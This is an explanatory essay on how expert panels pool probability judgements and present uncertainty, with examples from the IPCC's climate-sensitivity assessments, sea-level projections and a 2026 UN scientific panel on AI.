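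Informal consensus, in which a panel talks until it agrees on a statement, takes the least effort and is the method closest to how a chapter team works. Discussion can correct misunderstandings and bring out evidence that some members lacked. But it also favours senior and stubborn members, and the IPCC's own guidance warns that groups converge and become overconfident. Afterwards, nobody can reconstruct what each member thought before the meeting or how much they disagreed.

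Some panels combine private judgement with discussion. Experts advising the European Food Safety Authority did this for a 2021 opinion on processing animal by-products, *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*. They had nearly five weeks to give probability ranges for 52 combinations of process and hazard, without discussing them with each other. They then met to discuss what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from their evidence and arguments. An international panel could easily adopt this sequence because it requires no test questions or ranking of colleagues. However, the panel would not learn which members judge uncertainty badly.

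### Three experts and one decision

Suppose three experts put the probability of some harm at 2%, 10% and 40%. The harm would cost 100, and a measure that fully prevents it would cost 15, so the measure is worth taking if the probability is above 15%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss avoided | Worth a cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 17 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 10% | 10 | No |
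| Performance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 8% | 8 | No |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the choice of pooling rule decides whether the government acts.

Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that one of the three experts is right and that nobody can tell which. The highest answer contributes 13 of the 17 percentage points. To take the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst converts each probability into odds (1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3), multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts the result back. One advantage of this rule is that if all the experts later learn the same new fact and update correctly, it doesn't matter whether the analyst pools their views before or after the update. But a single expert who answers 0% forces the pooled probability to zero.

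The third row assumes that the expert who answered 2% did best on the test questions. If the expert who answered 40% had done best instead, the weights would be reversed, the pooled probability would be 27%, and the government should act. Of these rules, only performance weighting uses evidence about the experts. Cooke's data support it where good test questions exist, but his studies asked about quantities, and the method may work differently for a one-off probability like this one.

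Morgan prefers to show the range of judgements rather than pool them, because if experts rely on very different models of how the world works, the combined answer may represent nobody's view. None of the three experts believes 17%. Yet a minister who sees 2%, 10% and 40% side by side still has to decide about the measure. If she picks the middle answer, she has used the median as a pooling rule, and if she acts cautiously, she has given most of the weight to the highest. A panel can at least choose its rule before anyone has answered, explain it, and show whether a different rule would change the decision.

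### Panel choice and shared error

Whoever picks the panel can skew the result. If the organisers in the example invite a fourth expert who also answers 40%, the geometric mean of the odds rises from 10% to just over 15%, and the measure becomes worth taking. According to the flame-retardant elicitation, its mix of experts most certainly affected the outcome. Performance weights offer some protection, because a badly calibrated newcomer would get little or no weight. Morgan's approach of covering all the major schools of thought also helps, but somebody has to decide what counts as a major school. A narrative review can be manipulated in the same way, and the effect is harder to see.

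Weighting experts also creates a political problem for an international panel. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the method produced a combined answer that matched a single expert's. Governments that nominated the other members would probably not accept that person's judgement as the world's official estimate. Equal weights may be necessary for agreement, and on Cooke's evidence they give wider ranges but no worse calibration.

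Overconfidence is the best-documented weakness of expert judgement. Morgan cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people's ranges were consistently too narrow. But published science can be overconfident too. For over two decades, the recommended values for the speed of light had error margins that excluded the value physicists accept today. A panel that follows the literature inherits such margins, while one that asks experts for their own estimates can at least use test questions to identify who is overconfident.

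The objection that experts may share an error is harder to answer. Averaging cancels mistakes only if they point in different directions. If all the experts learned from the same faulty model, their agreement will look like strong evidence, but the pooled estimate will be as wrong as the individual ones. Test questions reveal the problem only if the model gets them wrong too, and they usually concern things that people have already measured. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that it can be difficult to check experts against known data when the phenomenon is unprecedented and poorly understood. If the experts record their reasons, outsiders have a chance to notice a common assumption, though the outsiders may well share it. A comprehensive review has no better defence, because the faulty model would dominate the literature too.

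### Spurious precision

A pooled estimate of 8% looks like a measurement, even if it comes from three people who disagree by a factor of 20. Some researchers object to giving any single distribution in such cases. According to *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections*, Le Cozannet and colleagues argue that what experts know about future sea level fits too many probability functions, and that other ways of representing uncertainty suit it better.

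A panel doesn't have to claim more precision than it has. The European Food Safety Authority lets experts give upper and lower bounds instead of a single probability. Organisers can also let experts abstain. Participants in the flame-retardant study complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", and they considered the distinction very important.

Many decisions need only a rough answer. In the example, the government needs to know whether the probability is above 15%. If the panel's bounds were 1% and 10%, the government could reject the measure without anyone settling on a figure. If they were 5% and 40%, the panel should say that it can't tell whether the measure is worth its cost. The government could then look for a cheaper measure or pay for research on the point on which the experts disagree.

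### How readers misread probability words

Panels often express their estimates in words, and readers interpret these words very differently. Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a 1951 US intelligence estimate that used the phrase "serious possibility", to which the analysts attached odds between 1:4 and 4:1. Scientists are no more consistent, and when Morgan asked members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they attached to "likely", the lowest probability that a member would still call likely varied by four orders of magnitude.

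The IPCC's likelihood scale is meant to prevent this. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested it on 223 volunteers from a US university community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought its authors had in mind for each. One group had no guide to the terms, while another could open the IPCC's table at any time. A response counted as consistent if its lowest and highest values both fell within the IPCC's range for the term.

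| Term | IPCC meaning | Consistent without the table | Consistent with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, and most of the other responses overlapped with the official range. But for "very unlikely", about half the volunteers in each group gave ranges entirely outside it. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale, which made strong findings sound weaker than the IPCC intended.

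A follow-up by Budescu and others in 24 countries found the same pattern. According to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, only a small minority read "very likely" as over 90%, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. Printing the numbers next to the words increased the share of correct readings, and doubled it for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that even with the numbers printed, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told them that some readers' own views of climate change may have influenced their answers.

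Readers can misunderstand a probability term badly enough to change a decision. A government that should act on any probability above 80% would fail to act if a report used "very likely" to mean 90% and the government read it as 70%, as most readers do. This is a reason not to use words alone, and it applies equally to a comprehensive review that calls a finding "likely". In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended putting a numerical range beside each term and letting authors narrow it where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)".

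## The case for publishing both, separately labelled

A third position is that governments need both a review of what researchers have found and an estimate of what to expect, in separate texts because these are different questions. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. According to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, the panel found the evidence on AI's macroeconomic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions. That finding belongs in a review, but a finance minister would probably still like to know what the panel's 40 members expect.

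Combining the review and the estimate in one text also weakens both. Authors who must back every sentence with a citation will trim their estimate to what they can cite, and a government that dislikes the panel's estimate has a reason to attack the account of the literature behind it.

A text that everyone has to agree on may also understate what many of its authors think. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the UN panel, told reporters at the launch that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result was the minimum all members accepted. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, without undue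 bias towards optimism or pessimism. Readers who therefore assume that it reflects the middle of the members' views will underestimate how worried the members are.

### Two reports from two institutions

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for two reports. It followed a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School. At the time, a UK-led report on advanced AI was nearing the end of its one-year mandate, and the UN was still negotiating over its own panel.

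They argue that no single process can meet all the demands on it. Governments accept findings more readily if they helped produce them, but involving governments is slow and can weaken the text. A broad scope attracts countries that care more about AI's benefits than its dangers, but it gives everyone more to disagree about. Relying only on peer-reviewed sources protects rigour but would exclude the most current data, which companies hold.

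Pouget and colleagues would therefore divide the work. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, with member states as deeply involved as they are in the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse the list of questions for this second report, but the academics would have editorial control. Trusted intermediaries could filter and anonymise company data before the academics used it.

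The second report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates, but they call the ratings initial indications. They define robustness as the ability to keep working without distortion from political or commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
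| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

None of the possible hosts is best overall. The safety institutes had technical staff and industry contacts, but they were new and came from a small group of friendly countries that did not include China. The OECD already publishes technical reports every year, which makes it "arguably a more reliable choice", though many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is less entangled in geopolitics but is often funded project by project. Pouget and colleagues advise against the UN as host because it would struggle to match the technical depth of a dedicated body, and because running both reports could compromise the independence of the second. If only one process were feasible, however, they think a UN-led scientific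 report would be the most viable.

Under the proposal to publish both, the two reports would support each other but stay independent. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the yearly report as an input, and the two bodies could grant each other observer status, hold joint events and share some advisers or staff. But the yearly report should not have to wait for a UN decision to be published, and nobody should press for its findings to match the UN's. The UN also should not rely on it as the only source on advanced AI, since some member states might then feel shut out. Formal ties may not be essential. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the UK government commissioned and published in 2006, influenced UN work through its quality and relevance.

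This plan divides the work by speed, scope and independence, which only partly matches the division between a review and an estimate. It would settle who writes each report, what evidence they may use and who approves the result, and on all three the yearly report is closer to a best estimate. Pouget and colleagues also see a particular danger of political dilution when a panel assigns likelihoods to future scenarios, and they expect independent authors to be freer to discuss forecasts. But they don't ask those authors for probabilities or say how the report should present disagreement, and both reports would mainly synthesise existing research. The reports would also cover different topics, so a minister could not compare a review and an estimate of the same risk unless the academics agreed to answer some of the UN's questions.

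The UN didn't follow the plan. It appointed scientists and other experts who serve in a personal capacity and control their own text, so its panel looks more like the proposed second body than the first. The UK-led report continued as the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer. He also co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa.

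### Separate voices within one process

A single panel can also keep its review apart from its members' judgements, most simply by publishing signed dissents. When the UK-led project published its interim report in 2024, Ireland's representative added a note of concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". Readers learned who disagreed, but not which finding Ireland would have changed. According to the UN panel's disclaimer, its report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't even tell who disagrees, or about what.

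A minority estimate is more useful because the dissenter has to commit to a number and a reason. Attaching names lets outsiders check later who was right, but it also exposes members to pressure from governments and employers. Someone who works for an AI company, as at least one member of the UN panel does, might find it awkward to sign a high estimate of the harm AI could do. A panel could publish minority estimates under code letters and keep the names on file.

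The chair can also publish a personal statement beside the collective text. Bengio and Ressa did this on July 1, 2026, the day the UN panel's report came out. A United Nations press release (2026) calls their message "personal", and the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists it as a separate document. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes the message's main passages, which are more forceful than the report.

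| Subject | Co-chairs' message | Panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risks | The race for advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" | The gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
| Who decides | A handful of companies and governments make the most consequential decisions about humanity's future | Many decisions about safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms" |
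| Political power | Concentration of capability "is becoming concentration of political power" | Concentration of capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture" |
| Sovereignty | The sovereignty of most nations "is at stake" | Most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit |

The message goes beyond the report mainly in confidence and interpretation. Both use the same facts, such as the private sector's 91% share of notable AI models in 2025, but the co-chairs describe as already happening what the panel says "may" or "could" happen.

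Their message is still not a best estimate. None of the passages that Media Rights Agenda quotes contains a probability or a date, so a reader can't tell whether the co-chairs put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%, or how large an error they mean by "grossly underestimated". A minister would learn that two well-informed people are very worried, but would have trouble weighing that worry against the cost of a policy.

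Bengio told reporters at the launch that the panel separates evidence from preferences because mixing them distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. A best estimate belongs with the evidence because it is a claim about the world that can turn out to be wrong, and the panel could publish one without recommending any policy. The phrase "tool of domination", which the co-chairs also used, is harder to classify because it both describes and condemns AI.

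### One finding in three versions

The three invented experts who put the probability of some harm at 2%, 10% and 40% can show the difference on the page. Suppose that each figure also comes from a published study, and that it refers to the period up to 2040. A review might say:

> Three studies put the probability of this harm by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 40%. The lowest estimate is based on the record of past incidents, and the highest on a projection of recent trends. Evidence is limited and agreement is low.

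A best estimate could be a single sentence:

> We think there is a 10% chance of this harm by 2040.

A panel that published both would print the review's text unchanged, and add in a separate document:

> This is the judgement of the panel's three members, not a finding from the literature. Before discussing the question, they wrote down probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%. The pooling rule we chose in advance gives 10%, and a simple average would give 17%. The member who answered 40% considers past incidents a poor guide because the technology has changed.

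In the earlier example, the measure is worth its cost if the probability is above 15%. A government with only the review wouldn't know whether to adopt it. With only the estimate, it would reject the measure without learning that one of the three experts puts the probability far above 15%. With both documents, the government would have an answer and know that another reasonable pooling rule would reverse it. It might then ask whether the record of past incidents still applies.

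The second document becomes more valuable when the members no longer believe the studies. If new evidence had raised all three members' estimates above 30% since the studies came out, the review would still have to report 2% to 40%. Without the members' own estimates, the government wouldn't know they had changed their minds.

### Lost labels, conflicting texts and double costs

Claims often lose their labels when other people repeat them. In the UN's press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". A timeline on a Danish United Nations website says the panel itself warned that AI could cause such harm. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* names Bengio as the source of a remark about deceptive AI, but lists it among "details from the preliminary report". According to The National's *UN warns AI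 is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the report "urged governments to strengthen international co-operation", although the panel says that it doesn't prescribe policy. Even Ressa told reporters that it was "the report's framing" that concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power, although this is almost word for word a sentence from her personal message.

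A number would probably lose its label even faster, and "UN panel sees 10% chance of disaster" would make an easy headline. The best protection is to put the label and the spread in the same sentence as the number, as in "three panel members gave estimates from 2% to 40%". Some journalists will still cut the label and the spread. But if the panel withholds the number, reporters can still quote the most dramatic sentence from a chair's statement, which tells readers less about how likely the harm is.

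Two texts can also appear to contradict each other. In an interview on September 15, 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio called the destruction of humanity one extreme possibility. Six days later, at a UN event that the newspaper covered in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. These positions are compatible, because the extreme possibility is an extrapolation, but someone who saw only the headlines would think the experts were contradicting themselves.

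Lobbyists could exploit such a gap by citing whichever document suits them. A panel can make this harder by explaining, in the estimate, every point where it departs from the review. If published estimates range from 10% to 60% and the members' own estimate is 5%, governments should know why. Explaining these differences is more difficult when two institutions write the documents. Pouget and colleagues are right that pressure to harmonise findings would threaten the yearly report's independence, but the two bodies could still publish a joint note on their differences without changing either text.

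Another problem with a chair's statement is that the other members don't get the same attention. At the September event Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful", which suggests a difference at least in emphasis. Governments may also wonder whether chairs with strong public views can oversee a balanced review. It would be fairer to ask all 40 members the same questions and publish all the answers, including the chairs'.

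The objection about cost is strongest if two institutions produce the reports, because they would need two secretariats and two rounds of review. Pouget and colleagues also expect some of the same scientists to work on both reports, and these scientists are already short of time. Ressa said the UN panel wrote its report in about a month and a half. Adding an estimate to an existing review takes much less work, because the members have already read the evidence. The European food safety experts mentioned earlier gave their private judgements within a few weeks. Test questions and training would add to the work, so a panel could reserve the full procedure for a few questions on which governments have to act soon and the review gives no clear answer.

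## Climate sensitivity, where the lines of evidence disagreed

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that halving the uncertainty about this quantity would save $10 trillion on average, if governments made the best use of the information. Expert panels have assessed climate sensitivity since 1979, sometimes with a best estimate and sometimes without, which makes it a good test of the two designs.

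### Why nobody can measure it directly

Nobody can double the planet's carbon dioxide and wait centuries for the result, so scientists have to infer the answer. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979), in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, usually known as the Charney report, explain the basic physics. A doubling traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space:

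- Warming = 4 / λ

Here λ is the extra heat loss, in watts per square metre, for each degree of warming. If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This feedback alone halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice add a little more by exposing darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the hardest part, because low clouds mainly cool the planet, high clouds probably warm it, and it is difficult to predict how warming will change either.

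From these simple considerations, Charney and colleagues put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8, which gives a warming of about 2.4°C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. The range extends further upwards than downwards because the warming is calculated by dividing by λ, so it rises steeply when λ is small. High sensitivities are therefore harder to rule out than low ones.

Scientists now rely on three main lines of evidence, each with its own problem:

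- **Process evidence:** They estimate each feedback from observations and detailed models, then add them up. Clouds contribute most of the uncertainty.
- **Historical evidence:** They compare the warming since the eighteenth century, about 1°C, with the heating that caused it. But aerosols (small particles, many of them from pollution) have hidden some of the warming, and nobody knows exactly how much.
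- **Ancient climates:** They study periods such as the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was 3 to 7°C colder. They have to reconstruct both the temperatures and their causes from indirect traces.

### Nine scientists and five simulations

In 1979 the White House's science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence on carbon dioxide and climate. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from July 23 to 27 and kept consulting each other over the following weeks. Their instructions included summarising "our best present understanding" for policymakers.

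The panel relied mainly on five simulations by two American groups, led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen. Only one had appeared in print, so a review restricted to published work would have excluded the other four. The panel knew those from an unpublished manuscript, a research proposal and personal communication.

The simulations gave warming of between 2 and 3.9°C. The panel asked why the results differed rather than just reporting the spread. It concluded that Hansen's models probably overstated the feedback from snow and ice, while two of Manabe's understated it, and that the two groups' treatments of rising moist air probably erred in opposite directions too. The panel therefore set a lower bound of 2°C, Manabe's lowest result, and an upper bound of 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's simulations.

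It then widened the range to allow for errors. It subtracted only 0.5°C at the bottom, because it had found no sign of a large cooling feedback that the models had missed, and added 1°C at the top, because high clouds were so uncertain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, "with the most probable value near 3°C". Charney and colleagues called their bounds "at best informed guesses" and did not say how likely the range was to contain the true value.

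The range proved durable. The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), a more comprehensive study, opened its climate chapter with excerpts from the Charney report and a successor. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), a review of one way of estimating sensitivity, reports that the IPCC's likely range stayed largely unchanged for decades afterward.

This could mean that the panel was right, or that later scientists stayed too close to its numbers. Sherwood and colleagues consider whether modellers discarded plausible models because their sensitivity fell outside the accepted range. If so, the Charney report influenced some of the evidence that later seemed to confirm it. But evidence from ancient climates and satellite observations of clouds also fits values within the range, and it depends much less on which models were kept. The panel's judgement therefore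 seems to have been good, though one success doesn't show that small panels usually do this well.

### Three IPCC reports

The IPCC's fourth report, in 2007, gave a range of 2 to 4.5°C and a most likely value of 3°C, according to Common Dreams (2013), a US news site. Six years later, the *Summary for Policymakers* of the fifth report's physical science volume lowered the bottom of the range back to 1.5°C and dropped the best estimate, citing in a footnote a "lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

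The fifth report still assigned probabilities, calling the range "likely", a sensitivity below 1°C "extremely unlikely" and one above 6°C "very unlikely". According to the IPCC, the new assessment reflected better understanding, longer temperature records and new estimates of the heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. Common Dreams attributed the wider range to recent research suggesting that a sensitivity as low as 1.5°C was possible.

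The sixth report, in 2021, restored the best estimate of 3°C and gave a narrower range than any of its predecessors.

| Assessment | Best estimate | Main range | Probability of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | Near 3°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Not stated |
| IPCC fourth report, 2007 | 3°C | 2–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC fifth report, 2013 | None | 1.5–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC sixth report, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | At least 66% |

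The 1979 and 2013 ranges have the same endpoints, but only the 2013 range came with an estimate of how often such a range should be expected to be wrong.

### How independent lines narrow a range

Between the fifth and sixth reports, Sherwood and 24 other scientists combined the three lines of evidence in a single calculation. The World Climate Research Programme sponsored the project, which followed a 2015 workshop. The text didn't go through government approval. The team reviewed the literature on each line at length, but also made new calculations and explicit judgements, so its report has features of both designs.

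The team first chose one definition of sensitivity for all the lines of evidence, because studies using slightly different definitions can appear to disagree when they don't. It defined sensitivity, S, as half the warming extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In climate models, the full equilibrium warming for a doubling is about 6% higher than S on average.

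It then applied Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a belief in the light of evidence. In simplified form:

- p(S | all evidence) ∝ p(S) × p(process evidence | S) × p(historical evidence | S) × p(ancient evidence | S)

The first term on the right is the prior, which describes how plausible each value of S is before anyone looks at the evidence. Each of the other terms is a likelihood, which measures how well a value of S would explain one line of evidence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until the probabilities add up to 100%.

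Suppose that sensitivity can only be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5°C, and that all five values are equally plausible at the start. The table shows what three invented lines of evidence would imply separately and together.

| Sensitivity | Line A alone | Line B alone | Line C alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 15% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 2°C | 40% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 3°C | 30% | 30% | 40% | 67% |
| 4°C | 10% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
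| 5°C | 5% | 15% | 10% | 1% |

The last column is the product of the three figures in each row, divided by the sum of the five products. The most likely value is 2°C on line A and 4°C on line B, but all three lines combined point to 3°C, the only value that fits each of them well. The combined probability that sensitivity is 1 or 5°C is 3%, compared with 20% from each line alone.

Averaging the three columns, as a panel might average its members' opinions, would leave that chance at 20%. Averaging makes sense for experts who have read much the same studies, because their agreement adds little information. Multiplying is justified for separate lines of evidence if their errors are independent, because each line adds new information.

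That condition is very important, and Sherwood and colleagues illustrate it with the example of measuring water temperature with a thermometer that has a typical error of 2°C. A second reading with an equally accurate instrument of a different kind reduces the error to 1.4°C, but a second reading with the same thermometer would probably repeat the first one's error. In the invented example, if line C were line A under another name, counting it again would cut the chance of 4°C from 22% to 8% without any new evidence.

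### What the three lines showed

The process evidence alone gave a median of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. Ancient cold periods pointed to about 2.5°C and warm ones to about 3.2°C. The cold periods provided the strongest evidence against high sensitivity, because a very sensitive climate should have cooled more during the ice age than it did.

The historical record provided the strongest evidence against low values, but it was hard to interpret. Simple calculations often gave results of around 2°C. One method that Sherwood and colleagues describe isolated the warming due to greenhouse gases and gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1°C. However, such calculations assume that the climate will respond to future warming as it has so far.

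Research on the "pattern effect" suggests that how much the planet warms depends partly on where the ocean warms. Warming in the western tropical Pacific tends to increase low cloud cover and the loss of heat to space, while warming in the eastern Pacific reduces low cloud cover. The east has warmed relatively little, so clouds have probably limited global warming so far. If the east catches up, as most models predict, clouds will limit warming less. The historical record is therefore compatible with a higher climate sensitivity than simple calculations implied.

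The main calculation, which combined all three lines of evidence, gave a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. Almost all the narrowing from the IPCC's 2013 range came from ruling out low values. Sherwood and colleagues say they intended this calculation mainly as a baseline for testing assumptions, rather than as a best or consensus estimate. They then changed the assumptions one at a time.

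| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Different prior (all values of S equally plausible) | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| No historical evidence | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| No evidence from ancient warm periods | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
| No evidence from ancient cold periods | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| No process evidence | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
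| No process evidence and the different prior | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |
| More room for surprises in several inputs | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |

The lower end of the sensitivity range moves little, while the upper end depends more on the prior. The baseline prior treats all strengths of each feedback as equally plausible, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the start. The alternative prior treats all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally plausible. This implies that the feedbacks tend to offset each other, which Sherwood and colleagues see no reason to assume, but they still include this prior among their plausible alternatives. They exclude the two calculations that omit process evidence, because omitting it would mean dismissing much of what is known about climate physics. Across the remaining alternatives, they conclude that the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90%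 range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

The team also looked for errors that could affect several lines of evidence at once. Climate models are an obvious possible source, since the team used them to interpret all three lines, but it argues that each line depends on different aspects of the models. The main exception is the pattern of warming in the Pacific. If the lack of warming in the east is a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models miss, both the process and the historical estimates are too high. When the team allowed for this in a calculation with only those two lines, the 90% range widened modestly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

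Readers who distrust the statistics can check the argument without them. For climate sensitivity to be 1.5°C or less, scientists would have to be separately wrong about clouds, the warming since industrialisation and ancient climates, all in the same direction. For it to be above 4.5°C, they would also have to have made several mistakes, but less implausible ones.

### Was the IPCC right to withhold an estimate in 2013?

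One answer is that the IPCC reported the state of knowledge honestly, since the lines of evidence pointed to different values and it said so in a footnote. A range can also be easier to defend than its centre, which may not be anyone's best estimate.

The methods for combining the evidence were also less mature. *Using the past to constrain the future* (2012) lists several unsolved problems, such as whether feedbacks are equally strong for different causes of warming and which estimates to combine. Sherwood and colleagues say that new analysis and understanding let them combine the lines of evidence in a way the research community had not been ready for. A formal calculation in 2013 might have used the low historical estimates without adjustment, and Bayes' rule would then have produced a narrow range in the wrong place.

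The opposing view is that assessments exist to judge between conflicting lines of evidence. Sherwood and colleagues call it a misconception that lines of evidence must conflict if they give different ranges. If one line shows that sensitivity is above 3°C and another that it is between 0 and 4°C, together they put it between 3 and 4°C. Two studies had already combined historical and ancient evidence in 2006, and both found narrower ranges. In the same year, *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* argued that rational decisions under uncertainty require people to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

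In the IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* from 2013, the European Union complained that policymakers would struggle to find the key messages because the draft did not link the various strands of evidence. The complaint was about the whole summary, but it fits the treatment of climate sensitivity well.

The IPCC's decision not to give a best estimate also left others to interpret the omission. Pearce (2013), writing on a University of Nottingham blog the day the summary came out, found the footnote potentially more interesting than the lower limit. Roy Spencer (2013), a critic of the IPCC, took the omission as a sign of "mounting contradictory evidence" about whether the climate responds strongly. The IPCC had put the chance of a value below 1°C at under 5%, and had not concluded that the response might be negligible.

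The second answer is stronger on the principle, and the first is stronger on the science available in 2013. Disagreement between lines of evidence is a reason to give a wide range, but not by itself a reason to omit the most likely value. Doubts about how to interpret the historical record were a better reason, but the IPCC didn't mention them in its footnote. Omitting the estimate also didn't keep that problem out of the assessment, because the IPCC still lowered the bottom of its range from 2 to 1.5°C, which was the wrong direction in light of later work.

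The IPCC could have published a provisional estimate, shown what each line of evidence implied separately, and explained which result it trusted least. If the estimate had turned out too low, readers could have traced the error to the historical studies.

### Disputes since 2021

The sixth report did not settle the question. Sherwood and colleagues had published their data and code, which made it easier for critics to challenge particular inputs. Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked their calculation in 2022 with different statistical assumptions and newer inputs, and got a central value of about 2.2°C. Hansen, whose early simulations the Charney panel had used, co-wrote a 2025 paper arguing for about 4.5°C, partly on the grounds that aerosols have hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. Both values fall outside the IPCC's likely range, but within the widest 90% range that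 Sherwood and colleagues considered plausible.

Other researchers start from the climate models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) combines the results of many models, giving more weight to those that the data support better. Sherwood and colleagues chose not to use the models' own sensitivities as evidence. The range across models had widened from 2.1–4.7°C in one generation to 1.8–5.6°C in the next, even as other evidence was narrowing the answer. Weighting can reduce the influence of the least realistic models, but it can't correct an error that they all share. The models may share an error in how they simulate the Pacific pattern, since none of the earlier generation fully reproduced it. Explaining that pattern is one of the most useful ways to test the current range, especially its upper end.

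## Sea level rise, where the published literature had a gap

The IPCC had several conflicting lines of evidence on climate sensitivity, but on sea level it lacked published projections of one of the most important components, the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Its 2007 report left future changes in this flow out of its main range for sea level rise, which started a long argument about whether it should have estimated them.

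### Why the flow of ice matters

According to the IPCC (2007), the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise sea level by about 64 m. They lose ice through surface melting, which depends mainly on air temperature, and through glaciers that flow to the coast, where the ice breaks off or melts in the ocean. Many of these glaciers end in floating ice shelves, which hold back the ice behind them. When a shelf thins or collapses, the glaciers can speed up.

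Scientists saw glaciers accelerate around the turn of the century. A large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica disintegrated between January 31 and March 5, 2002, and the glaciers behind it accelerated. Greenland's Jakobshavn glacier, which lost its floating tongue, doubled its speed in the late 1990s. The IPCC reported accelerations in West Antarctica that took only a few years but reached up to about 150 km inland.

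West Antarctica causes the most concern because most of its inland ice rests on bedrock below sea level. If the ice thins enough, its edge floats off the bedrock. The ice behind then meets less friction, flows faster and thins further, so the retreat can sustain itself. The region holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m.

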